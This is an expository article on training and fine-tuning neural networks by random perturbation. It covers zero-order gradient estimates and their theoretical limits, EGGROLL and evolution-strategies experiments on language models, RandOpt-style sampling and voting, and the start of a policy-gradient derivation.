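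But each estimate also includes the effects of all the other weights. In the two-parameter model, where the true slopes are −16 for *a* and −8 for *b*, adding 0.01 to *a* while subtracting 0.01 from *b* gave *a* an estimated slope of −8, which is the slope of *a* minus the slope of *b*. The next pair moved both parameters the same way and gave −24, the sum of the two slopes. The other weights' effects average out only over many random perturbations.

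Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, calculate the size of this error. If every weight moves up or down at random by the same small amount, then

average squared error of the estimate / squared length of the gradient = (d − 1)/n

where *n* is the number of random directions, each tested together with its opposite. In the two-parameter model, one direction should give a ratio of 1, and it does. The estimates of −8 and +8 miss the true slopes by 8 and 16, which makes a squared error of 320, and the squared length of the gradient is also 320. With a billion parameters and 1,000 directions, the ratio is about a million, so the error is about 1,000 times as long as the gradient.

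Training can still make progress with estimates this bad, because the errors point in different directions from one step to the next while the gradient changes slowly. But the steps must be short enough that the errors don't raise the loss more than following the gradient lowers it. In Chaubard and colleagues' analysis, the largest step guaranteed to work shrinks by a factor of 1 + (*d* − 1)/*n*. A program can therefore test few directions per step and take many tiny steps, or test many directions and take fewer, longer steps. The total number of evaluations is about the same either way, as long as *n* is well below *d*.

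### What the theorems establish

In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) studied a method that draws a random direction, measures the slope along it, and moves along it by an amount proportional to that slope. They proved that such methods usually need at most *d* times as many steps as standard gradient methods, where *d* is the number of parameters. The theorem covers convex functions, which have no separate valleys to get stuck in.

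The proof uses the same trade-off between error and step length. *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011), an earlier version of the paper, showed that the estimated gradient is right on average, but its squared length averages up to *d* + 4 times that of the true gradient, so the method has to take shorter steps. For smooth convex functions, the gap to the best possible value after *k* steps shrinks like *d*/*k*, compared with 1/*k* for gradient descent. Since computing a whole gradient takes only about as much computation as a few function evaluations, the slowdown measured in computation is also of order *d*.

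This is an upper limit on the slowdown, and a cleverer method might do better. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that in the worst case none can, apart from constant factors. In their setting, each step draws a random example, and the algorithm can measure the loss on it at one or more parameter settings of its choice. The table shows how the number of steps needed to get within ε of the best possible loss grows, leaving out constant factors:

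| What the algorithm learns from each example | Steps needed | With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole gradient | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| The loss at two settings | d/ε² | 10 million |
| The loss at one setting | at least d²/ε² | 10 billion |

A second measurement on the same example helps so much because examples differ in difficulty. If a program tests two settings on different examples, most of the difference in loss may come from the examples. Testing both settings on the same example removes this noise, just as two pupils are easier to compare when they have taken the same exam. Yom reaches the same *d*² informally, by assuming that the noise in the scores is much larger than the improvements.

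Taking more measurements per example reduces the number of steps further, and with about *d* measurements per example, guessing needs no more steps than gradient descent. The total number of measurements doesn't fall, though, because each step uses about *d* of them.

These lower limits apply to the hardest problems in a broad class. To compare two measurements with a full gradient, Duchi and colleagues used linear losses whose slopes can point in any of the *d* directions, so the algorithm can't narrow its search. Many problems have more structure. Suppose a network has a billion parameters, but its loss depends on only *k* independent combinations of them. Most of a random step then consists of changes that don't affect the loss, so the step can safely be much longer. In Yom's formula, the penalty for curvature shrinks to *k*/*d* of its former size, and the average improvement from the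 best random step rises from 1/*d* to 1/*k* of a gradient step's. If *k* is 1,000, a thousand random steps reduce the loss, on average, as much as one gradient step.

The theorems are therefore strong evidence that guessing takes a lot of computation when many parameters matter independently. They don't show that guessing must fail on every large network, since the number of parameters that matter independently may be far smaller than the total. They also assume convexity, which neural networks lack, although Nesterov also gives bounds for reaching a level point on nonconvex functions.

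Guessing can also work better than backpropagation when the gradient is available but useless. Yom's example is a mathematical version of repeatedly cutting and stretching a piece of taffy, with two adjustable parameters and a reward for where a point ends up on average. Tiny differences grow at every repetition, so the gradient that backpropagation calculates over many repetitions becomes too large to be useful. Running the process at slightly different parameter values and comparing the average rewards gives a good estimate of the true slope, and with only two parameters this takes little computation.

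Besides hidden software and limited memory, Nesterov gives programmers' time as a practical reason to do without gradients, since it may cost more than the extra computation. He recalls that when researchers learned in the early 1980s how little computation gradients take, there seemed to be no case left for gradient-free methods, and hardly anyone used them for decades.

### What scores can teach at all

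The theorems above are about how many measurements a method needs to follow a slope. But on some problems the scores have no useful slope. In the 2000s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of evolution for studying which abilities could evolve in a feasible number of generations.

In Valiant's model, an organism is a rule that responds yes or no to each combination of conditions in its surroundings, such as heat, light and the presence of some chemical. The organism's performance is the correlation between its responses and those of an ideal rule. In each generation, a fixed procedure produces a limited number of mutants and tests each in a limited number of situations. If some mutants do clearly better than their parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that performs about as well can replace the parent.

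A class of ideal rules is *evolvable* if this process reliably gets close to any rule in the class using feasible numbers of generations, mutants and tests. "Feasible" means that these numbers grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of conditions. Exponential growth, such as doubling with each extra condition, is too fast.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability in this sense is equivalent to learning from correlations alone. Such a learner can propose any rule it can compute efficiently and find out roughly how well that rule correlates with the right answers, but it never sees an individual example with its answer. Part of the proof converts any such learning method into a procedure for producing mutants. Selection can therefore do more than hill climbing with simple random mutations would suggest, if the mutation procedure is sophisticated enough.

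Parity rules are a standard example of what this kind of learning can't do. Suppose there are 20 switches, and the right answer is "yes" if an odd number of the switches in some secret group are on. Guessing any other group, even one that differs by a single switch, gives the right answer for exactly half of all the settings. Every wrong guess therefore gets the same score, so scores can't help choose among the million or so possible groups. But someone who sees individual examples can find the group easily, because each example gives an equation for which switches are in it, and a few more than 20 random examples are normally enough to solve the equations.

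This limit usually applies to gradient descent too, because although it trains on individual examples, it usually averages over them. When the loss is squared error, the slope for each weight is the average of the prediction error times the rate at which the prediction changes with that weight. The right answers affect this average only through their correlation with that rate. One backward pass over a large batch therefore gives one correlation for every weight, whereas evaluating a candidate gives a single number. So gradient descent with large batches learns from the same kind of information as Valiant's organisms, but gets far more of it for the same computation. Like them, it has great difficulty with large parity problems.

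Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues showed in 2021 that stochastic gradient descent can, in principle, learn more than can be learned from averages over the data. If the computer calculates gradients precisely enough for the size of the batch, the gradients retain information about individual examples. A specially designed network can store this information in its weights and use it to carry out any feasible method of learning from examples, including solving the equations for parity. With coarser gradients or larger batches, gradient descent can learn only what can be learned from averages.

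This gives gradient training a theoretical advantage over selection in Valiant's model. But the proof uses specially built networks and doesn't show that ordinary networks learn this way. For the networks developers train, the difference in how much computation each method needs to get the same information is probably much more important.

### Training a network from scratch by guessing

When OpenAI announced the work of Salimans and colleagues on evolution strategies (ES) in 2017, it said that most ordinary learning problems would not benefit from ES. In preliminary tests on recognising handwritten digits, estimating the gradient with ES could be as much as 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

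Since then, researchers have made each guess much faster. Guesses were slow mainly because every copy of a network had its own random number for every weight, and the computer spent most of its time fetching those numbers instead of calculating. Sarkar and colleagues avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. For each table of weights, it draws one random number per row and one per column, then multiplies a weight's row and column numbers to get the noise for that weight. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of nearly 17 million. With large populations and models with billions of parameters, this made training about a hundred times faster than standard ES.

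Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries information forward. All its weights were 8-bit integers. It had no ordinary activation functions, which normally let a network compute more than straight-line relationships, and relied instead on the clipping that occurs when a result is too large for an 8-bit integer. Backpropagation is awkward for such a network because integers can't change by tiny amounts, but ES only requires running the network.

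The researchers varied the population from 2 to 1,048,576 perturbed copies. The largest populations did much better than a population of 2, and the best model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text. A transformer, the design behind most large language models, reached 3.58 when they trained it using backpropagation and plain stochastic gradient descent. Bits per byte measure the same kind of loss as before, but with logarithms to base 2, so the two models gave the correct next byte a typical probability of about 9.5% and 8.4%, respectively.

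This does not show that guessing beat backpropagation as a way of training the same network. The two models had the same number of layers, the same width and the same amount of data per step, but they differed in other important ways:

- **Architecture.** EGGROLL trained a recurrent network with integer weights, while backpropagation trained a transformer with ordinary 32-bit numbers.
- **Optimiser.** Developers seldom train transformers with plain stochastic gradient descent, because methods such as Adam usually work much better.
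- **Compute.** The run with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one of the chips that train neural networks).

Sarkar and colleagues reasonably present the result as a way to use extra computation when data is limited. The experiment also shows that ES can train a language model that ordinary backpropagation can't easily handle. But the baseline was weak, so 180 is not a good estimate of how much more computation guessing needs than backpropagation.

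### A comparison at equal cost

Chaubard and colleagues provide a better comparison. The error in an estimated slope depends on how many other weights change at the same time, so they tried to make guessing more efficient by changing the network. They sorted 100 billion bytes of educational web text into clusters and trained a separate small recurrent network, or expert, on each cluster. Each expert had its own loss, so changes to one expert added no noise to the estimates for another. When the finished model predicts text, it averages the predictions of up to four experts chosen to suit the passage.

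With four experts, scoring each one separately instead of adding their losses cut the squared error of the estimated gradient by a factor of 4.02, close to the predicted 4. After 1,000 more training steps from the same starting weights, separate scoring also gave a loss 0.035 lower. The benefit was still measurable late in training, but it was only about 0.0003 after 10,000 steps.

At a fixed budget, a moderate split worked best. All the models in the following comparison had about 8.4 million parameters and about 150 GPU-hours of training. The loss uses natural logarithms, as in the first section:

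| Model | Random directions per step | Steps | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 64 | 65,000 per expert | 1.76 |
| One network | 64 | 30,000 | 2.00 |
| One network | 256 | 1,320 | 2.11 |
| One network | 1,024 | 839 | 2.00 |
| One network trained with EGGROLL | about 1 million perturbed copies | 7,400 | 2.21 |

For the single network, testing 1,024 directions per step gave much better estimates than testing 64, but it left time for far fewer steps and ended with the same loss. The EGGROLL run used a different type of recurrent network and different settings, so its higher loss doesn't show that its noise is worse.

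Splitting the model into 256 experts made the estimates far more accurate, but each expert was very small and could not learn from the whole collection of text. This version reached a loss of 1.68 after about 41,900 GPU-hours.

Chaubard and colleagues also trained models of the same total size with backpropagation, and these did far better:

| Model | Guessing, 50 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, 50 GPU-hours | Guessing, 100 GPU-hours | Backpropagation, about 100 GPU-hours |
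|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 2.12 | 1.02 | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| Two experts | 1.94 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 1.05 |
| Eight experts | 2.09 | 1.18 | 2.02 | 1.18 |

A loss of 2.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 12% for the correct next byte, and a loss of 1.02 to 36%. Splitting the network into experts helped guessing but hurt backpropagation. Backpropagation has no noise from other experts for the split to remove, and it loses the benefit of learning from all the text together.

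Chaubard and colleagues report losses at equal budgets, not how much more computation guessing would need to match backpropagation. But training their 256-expert model by guessing took more than 800 times as much computation as training the single network by backpropagation for 50 hours, and its loss was still much higher. Guessing with these models would therefore need more than 800 times the computation to reach the same loss, if it could reach it at all. The hardware and training settings differed between the two methods, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

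Even these runs didn't rely entirely on guessing. Chaubard and colleagues calculated the slopes in the networks' output layers exactly, using a simple formula that doesn't require passing anything back through the rest of the network. They used random perturbations for the rest, so they had fewer slopes to estimate. The experiments also cover only small recurrent networks and one collection of training text.

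### Cheaper noise and the remaining cost

EGGROLL's way of generating noise could itself be a problem, because multiplying row numbers by column numbers can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible perturbations. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, worked out what this restriction costs. For a table with *m* rows and *n* columns, and *N* random directions tested in opposite pairs, they found that

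relative squared error = (mn + 1 + 2(m + n + 1))/N

if the perturbations are small enough for the loss to change in a straight line. With independent noise for every weight, the numerator would be just *mn* + 1. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the restriction therefore increases the squared error by only 0.098%. Nearly all the error comes from the number of weights, *mn*, which cheaper noise doesn't change.

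Kaya and Hashemi also found that the restricted noise can bias the average step. They constructed a score with a peak where EGGROLL's average update pushes nearby parameters away from the peak, even though ordinary gradient ascent would bring them back. The bias disappears when the score is a quadratic function, and it shrinks quickly as the perturbations get smaller. It therefore limits what anyone can prove about EGGROLL in general but may not matter much in practice.

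Their measurements on a language model with 0.6 billion parameters support this. They estimated the slopes for blocks of 256 weights using 8,192 random directions, or 32 per weight. The estimates had an overlap of about 0.98 with the gradient from backpropagation, close to what the formula gives for sampling error alone. By the same formula, estimating the whole model's gradient that accurately would take about 15 billion directions, each needing two runs of the model. That is about 25 directions per weight, slightly fewer than for the small blocks, because the restriction on the noise adds less error in large tables.

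Training doesn't need such accurate estimates at every step, and Kaya and Hashemi found a way to produce them with fewer evaluations. They compare each perturbed copy's score with the average score of the other copies, rather than with the score of the opposite perturbation, so each direction takes one evaluation instead of two. For the same number of evaluations, this roughly halves the squared error, but the number of directions needed still grows in proportion to the number of weights. They tested the method only on language models already pretrained with backpropagation, where a population of perturbed copies far smaller than these figures suggest can be useful.

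## Why random guessing can improve a model that is already trained

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies (ES) to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, which means training pretrained models further for a particular task. They adjusted every weight and tested only 30 random perturbations per step, although on the figures so far, guessing should be hopeless for models this large. Earlier ES work had used 10,000 or more perturbed copies per step on networks with at most a few million weights.

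### Thirty guesses for billions of weights

Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Each perturbed copy got a score for its finished answers and no other feedback. The copies always chose their likeliest next word, so their scores differed only because their weights did. Qiu and colleagues compared ES with several versions of PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning methods that sample answers and use backpropagation to make the better ones likelier. The models came from two open families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama:

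| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning result | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 13.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 31.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 43.8% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.9% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 47.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

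ES outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned the reinforcement learning settings for each model and used the same ES settings for all of them.

On harder maths, ES did only about as well as reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 53% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, before fine-tuning. Three versions fine-tuned with ES solved 77% to 81%, and three published models trained with reinforcement learning solved 78% to 81%. ES also raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%, and a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI from 0.2% to 29.5%.

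Reinforcement learning also relies on trials, but it varies the model's answers rather than its weights. These results therefore compare two kinds of trial and error, and they don't show that guessing beats calculated gradients in general. Still, it is surprising that varying billions of weights at random works at all with so few tries.

An earlier method, MeZO (Malladi et al., 2023), fine-tuned language models using only scores. According to Qiu and colleagues, it saved a lot of memory but performed no better than other methods.

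### Do only a few directions matter?

The usual explanation is that few directions in parameter space matter after pretraining, so guessing takes far fewer tries than you would expect from the number of parameters.

Evidence for this predates the ES results. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked why a few hundred or a few thousand examples are enough to fine-tune a model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Instead of adjusting each parameter separately, they trained a much smaller number of variables, each of which changes many parameters together. This worked about as well as training every parameter.

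Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to ES in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. They suggest that the score curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in the rest, and that the number of sharp directions doesn't grow in proportion to the model's size. If so, a random perturbation improves the model when its small component in those few directions is favourable. Its components in the billions of other directions hardly affect the score, so a great many different perturbations improve the model.

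To test this, they made 240 perturbed copies of each of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how each copy's score changed on school maths problems, science questions and a test of common sense. They then worked out how much improvement to expect from the best of *N* copies. It rose quickly at first and levelled off at around 30 to 40 copies. The larger models didn't need more copies than the smaller ones.

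The levelling off is weaker evidence than it seems. If the changes in score follow a bell curve, the best of 30 guesses is about 2.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 60 is only about 2.3, so the gains shrink at around the same point whatever produces the curve. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such diminishing returns are generic. A uniform slope would also produce a bell curve, however many parameters the model has, because half of all small perturbations point at least slightly uphill.

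The larger models' tolerance of the noise is more telling. A perturbation with the same σ is almost four times as long in a model with 7 billion parameters as in one with 0.5 billion. If every parameter contributed the same downward curvature, the damage would be 14 times as great. Yet each task had a range of noise sizes at which the best of 30 copies beat the original at every model size. This fits the idea that most directions are nearly flat, though Liang and colleagues inferred the curvature from such effects rather than measuring it directly.

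They also noticed that with fixed settings, the training score often rises and then falls under both ES and GRPO. They attribute the decline to random movement in the flat directions, which keeps accumulating after the model has made most of the gains available in the sharp ones. Eventually this movement lowers the score by more than the remaining gains raise it. They reproduced the pattern in a simple model with 128 directions, 16 of them twenty times as sharply curved as the others. Larger populations reduced the late decline because they add less random movement at each step.

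Thirty copies aren't always enough. When a scorer marks answers only as right or wrong, a small perturbation may leave all the marks unchanged, and ES can't learn from copies with tied scores. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends a pilot test to measure how often this happens. If each perturbation has probability *q* of being uninformative, the probability that all *N* are uninformative is *qᴺ*. Keeping *qᴺ* below 5% takes 29 perturbations if *q* is 0.9, but 299 if *q* is 0.99.

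### When every copy is worse than its parent

*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) found that, for most of training in these experiments, ES does not work by moving towards those of the 30 copies that are better than their parent, the current model.

They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on Countdown and, separately, on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. Each run had 500 steps, and at each step they tested the parent and its 30 copies on the same 800 problems. At first, a sizable share of the copies beat the parent, but partway through training that share fell to zero or nearly zero. The parent still kept improving.

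Suppose, for example, that the parent solves 60% of the problems, and that two copies of it are perturbed in exactly opposite directions. The slope adds 1 point to one copy's score and subtracts 1 point from the other's, but the score also curves downwards, which lowers both by 5 points. The copies solve 56% and 54%, both worse than the parent, but comparing them still shows in which direction the score slopes upwards. A step one tenth as long in that direction gains 0.1 points from the slope and loses 0.05 points from the curvature, because the loss from curvature shrinks with the square of the distance. The new parent therefore solves 60.05%.

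The same reasoning applies to 30 random perturbations because in billions of dimensions they all have almost exactly the same length. Curvature therefore worsens their performance by roughly the same amount, and their ranking still reflects the slope. To check this, Dailey and colleagues tested 300 perturbations at several lengths. The ones that did relatively well when short usually also did relatively well when long, even at lengths where all of them were worse than the parent.

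ES then combines the perturbations, in this version with negative weights for those whose scores are below average. The uphill parts add up, while the sideways parts largely cancel. If the score is a uniform slope,

uphill movement = α

sideways movement = α√((d − 1)/N)

where α is the step size, *d* is the number of weights and *N* is the number of copies. With 7 billion weights and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does uphill. This is the same ratio of error to gradient as in the previous section.

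The step nevertheless works, because it is short. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, it is about one eleventh as long as a perturbation, so curvature costs it only about 1/120 as much. But it can move uphill by as much as half the distance that a typical perturbation moves up or down the slope. With curvature included, the average gain per step is roughly

α|g|²/S − α²C/2N

Here |*g*| is the length of the gradient, *C* is the curvature added up over all directions, and *S* is the spread of the copies' scores divided by σ. The few-directions explanation matters because *C* can be small, even with billions of weights, if most directions are nearly flat. The model can then tolerate a lot of sideways movement.

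The formula also helps explain why 30 copies are enough. The population size appears only in the second term, so once that term is small, adding more copies barely helps. In tests on Sudoku, the improvement per step leveled off at about 30 copies. But that number depends on the step size. A larger population makes longer steps safe, and by the same formula, doubling both *N* and α doubles the gain. There is therefore still a trade-off between taking many steps with few copies each and taking fewer steps with many copies each.

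In the runs that learned fastest, nearly every copy failed to beat its parent. Smaller perturbations would have produced more copies that did, but when Dailey and colleagues tried them, training made much less progress. The score is jagged at small scales because a tiny change in the weights can flip a few answers for no useful reason. With small perturbations, these flips obscure the slope.

The paradox also appeared in an image-recognition network with 60,000 parameters that started from random weights, so it isn't unique to pretrained language models. It explains how ES can make progress without finding a better copy, but not why pretraining keeps the computation manageable with billions of weights.

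*Hyper-ES* (2026) uses the same geometry to reach a more pessimistic conclusion, that repeated steps in irrelevant directions can carry the model far from its pretrained weights. It therefore restricts the search to a small space built from directions that lower the loss, which makes the guesses much less blind. *Evolutionary Strategies at Scale lead to Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, gives this worry some support, reporting that ES can make a model lose earlier skills.

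### Is this still guess-and-check?

In these runs, a method that keeps a change only if it helps would have got no further than the parent, because all 30 copies would have been worse. ES continues because it uses the scores only to set a direction. It keeps none of the candidates, so it only partly fits the definition.

Dailey and colleagues also tried a method closer to selection. At each step they picked the best of the 30 perturbations, shrank it to the length of an ordinary ES step, and applied it to the parent. The model improved over 500 steps but did clearly worse than with ordinary ES, as expected from their simplest formula. The best of 30 perturbations points about twice as far uphill as a typical one, but it also includes all of its own sideways movement. When it is shrunk to the same length as the ordinary ES step, which combines all 30 perturbations, it moves the model only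 about 37% as far uphill. Most of the useful information is therefore in the other 29 copies, including the worst ones, which help identify directions to avoid.

Dailey and colleagues think ES differs enough from both gradient descent and other evolutionary methods to count as a paradigm shift, which seems too strong. Someone who measures the slope near the top of a hill by testing a point on each side may find both points lower than the start, but can still learn which way is up by comparing them. ES measures the slope very poorly, and the new finding is that this works on billions of weights. Calling such a poor measurement an estimate of the gradient may give the wrong impression, but the gradient is the only part of it that doesn't average out.

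Something loosely similar happens in biology. In a population that mixes its genes, selection can improve the average traits even if every member is less fit than an imaginary individual with exactly average traits would be. But the population is still made up of surviving variants, whereas ES discards every copy.

### Guessing once and taking a vote

Early in the ES runs, before the paradox appeared, many random copies beat the parent. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that the simplest form of guess-and-check can exploit this. Their method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly perturbed copies of a pretrained model, scores each on a small set of problems, and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. No guess builds on an earlier one, so the computer can test them all at once. RandOpt meets every part of the definition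 of guess-and-check search.

Gan and Isola tested the method on maths, programming, story writing and chemistry, using models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. With the same training computation, the method matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES in most cases. One run with 2,000 guesses took 3.2 minutes on 200 chips and reached 70% on Countdown.

The comparison favours RandOpt in one respect, because it gave 50 answers to each question while the models trained with PPO and GRPO gave one. When those models and the ES model could also vote 50 times, their accuracy on Countdown rose to about 79% for a 7-billion-parameter model from the open OLMo family. RandOpt's single best copy did much worse than its 50 copies together. Gan and Isola showed that a single model can replace the vote if it is trained on the best copies' answers with ordinary gradient descent. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's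 accuracy on school maths problems from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the full vote.

How well RandOpt works depends heavily on how capable the model already is. Gan and Isola randomly perturbed Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the share of perturbations that improved the score by at least a given amount. The share rose steadily with model size. They describe good solutions as a thicket around a large model and a needle in a haystack around a small one. On Countdown, RandOpt did nothing for a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, helped a little at 0.5 billion, and helped a lot from about 1.5 billion up. For models without pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size.

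Across seven tasks, the perturbations that helped most with one often harmed others, especially in larger models. This may explain how a pretrained model can be a good compromise for predicting text in general, while different small changes to its weights would make it better at each task.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting. They trained a small network to continue curves, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves, from their opening stretch. They then made 1,000 random perturbations of the network and looked for copies that correctly continued a particular straight line. The result depended on the pretraining:

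- **No pretraining.** Small perturbations hardly changed the network's output, and no copy came close to the line.
- **Pretraining on many kinds of curve.** The copies continued the line in many different ways, typical of the curves in the training data, and some of them were nearly right.
- **Pretraining on straight lines only.** The original network already continued the line almost perfectly, so guessing had nothing to add.

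Guessing therefore worked when gradient descent had already taught the network a range of behaviours that small changes to its weights could bring out. Guessing selected among those behaviours, which is much easier than producing them from random weights, so Gan and Isola's results don't conflict with the poor results of training from scratch by guessing.

Success by random guessing can also mean that a test is too easy. Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio drew this conclusion in 2001 about some of the standard test problems of the time, which random guessing could solve. Some of RandOpt's gains are superficial. With RandOpt, a 3-billion-parameter model reached 86.7% accuracy on school maths problems. Of this, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. Much of GRPO's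 gain also came from fixing the format. Gan and Isola found that the benefits level off with more guesses and larger models, and they leave open whether random guessing can teach a model a substantially new skill.

### Are the better models really nearby?

The original study reported gains of up to 52.8 percentage points. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but doubted the explanation. When they added noise to all the weights of an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, its accuracy on Countdown rose from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to only one component of the first layer gave at least 85% of that improvement, whichever component they chose.

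Dufour and colleagues then left the weights unchanged. To choose its next word, a language model gives a score to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. They made each copy by adding a fixed random number to each of these scores, so one copy might be slightly more likely to write "so" and another "therefore". They selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote, as RandOpt does. With 1,000 guesses per method, these output biases raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 81.3%, while weight noise raised it to 74.7%.

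The two methods differ less than those figures suggest. Weight noise reached 80.7% with 5,000 guesses, and when both methods had 5,000, Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Output biases did better in three of the other six and worse in three. But equal performance is enough for their argument, because it shows that the gains don't require special models among the nearby weights.

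They also tried voting without selection. For this, the original model answers each question 50 times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and the most common answer wins. The table gives the OLMo model's accuracy with each method:

| Task | Original model | Weight noise, best 50 of 5,000 | Output biases, best 50 of 1,000 | Vote without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
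| School maths (GSM8K) | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |

For this model, voting alone provides most of RandOpt's improvement. A vote doesn't score candidates or keep the better ones, so most of the improvement doesn't require guess-and-check. Selection was more useful for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers are less reliable. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at most 34.3% on Countdown by voting alone, and 37.4% with weight noise and selection.

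Dufour and colleagues expect the two kinds of noise to behave alike because a small change in the weights shifts the scores of the possible next words roughly in proportion to the change. In their tests, this approximation reproduced about 90% of the cases in which weight noise changed the model's choice of word. They add that useful structure may still exist among the nearby weights, especially in models larger than the ones they tested. Their argument applies more to RandOpt's vote than to ES, which builds up changes over hundreds of steps and ends with a single model that gives one answer.

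Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, looked for individual copies that were really better than the original model. For each of 18 language models, they made 300 randomly perturbed copies, kept the 20 that scored best on a set of school maths problems, and tested those 20 on new problems. They counted a copy as an expert if it still outscored the original. The search found experts in 12 of the 18 models, but on average only about a fifth of the selected copies qualified. Many of the others had evidently been helped by luck on the first set of problems. A search with 5,000 guesses might have found experts in some of the other six models.

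Their explanation combines the ideas that solutions are nearby and that few directions matter. They argue that a pretrained model already has most of the abilities that fine-tuning appears to add, and that a small adjustment is enough to bring them out. To show this, they added a list of numbers to each layer's output. They chose the numbers by training and used the same ones for every question. Across 17 tasks, this raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that learns a compact change to the weights, reached 74.5%. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the lists contained about 40,000 numbers in total, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA.

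Random guessing should then succeed when many different pushes would work. For nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input, Gröger and colleagues measured how far they could rotate or rescale a successful push before it lost half its effect. In the models where the search found an expert on at least one of these behaviours, it found experts in none of the quarter of cases that allowed the least variation, and in 17% of the quarter that allowed the most.

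A push can't bring out an ability that the model lacks. Gröger and colleagues tested this on versions of an OLMo model saved at different stages of pretraining, trying to make each one write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training text, the fixed push produced only 7 or 8 of the scripts, although the model could already learn at least 40 with LoRA. After 105 billion tokens, the push produced between 38 and 41.

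## Reinforcement learning and how much each trial can teach

Developers often use reinforcement learning to bring out abilities that a pretrained model already partly has. The model's answers are guesses, but after a grader scores them, backpropagation calculates how to change every weight to make the better answers more likely.

### From a grade to a gradient

The backward pass generally can't go through the grader, so the grade doesn't provide slopes for the weights. A few lines of algebra give another way to estimate them.

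Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, and r(y) the reward for that answer. The average reward is

J = sum over all answers of π(y) × r(y)

The weights affect the probabilities but not the reward for a given answer, so

∇J = sum of r(y) × ∇π(y)

The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by that quantity, so ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y). This gives

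∇J = sum of π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

The right-hand side is the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y) over the answers the model gives. There are too many possible answers to list, but a program can estimate the average by sampling a few. This estimate is the policy gradient. *Iterative RandOpt* credits the basic method, REINFORCE, to a 1992 paper by Williams.

For a language model, log π(y) is the sum of the log probabilities of the answer's tokens. Pretraining calculates the slopes of such sums for text that people wrote. Policy gradient training calculates them for text that the model wrote and multiplies them by the reward.

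Suppose a model has one weight, *w*, and answers a question correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)), currently 25%. The slope of the log probability is 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for the wrong one. Each sample gives an estimate of the slope of the success rate, found by multiplying the reward by the slope of the log probability. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the estimate is 0.75 for a quarter of the samples and 0 for the rest. The average is 0.1875, which equals the slope of the success rate.

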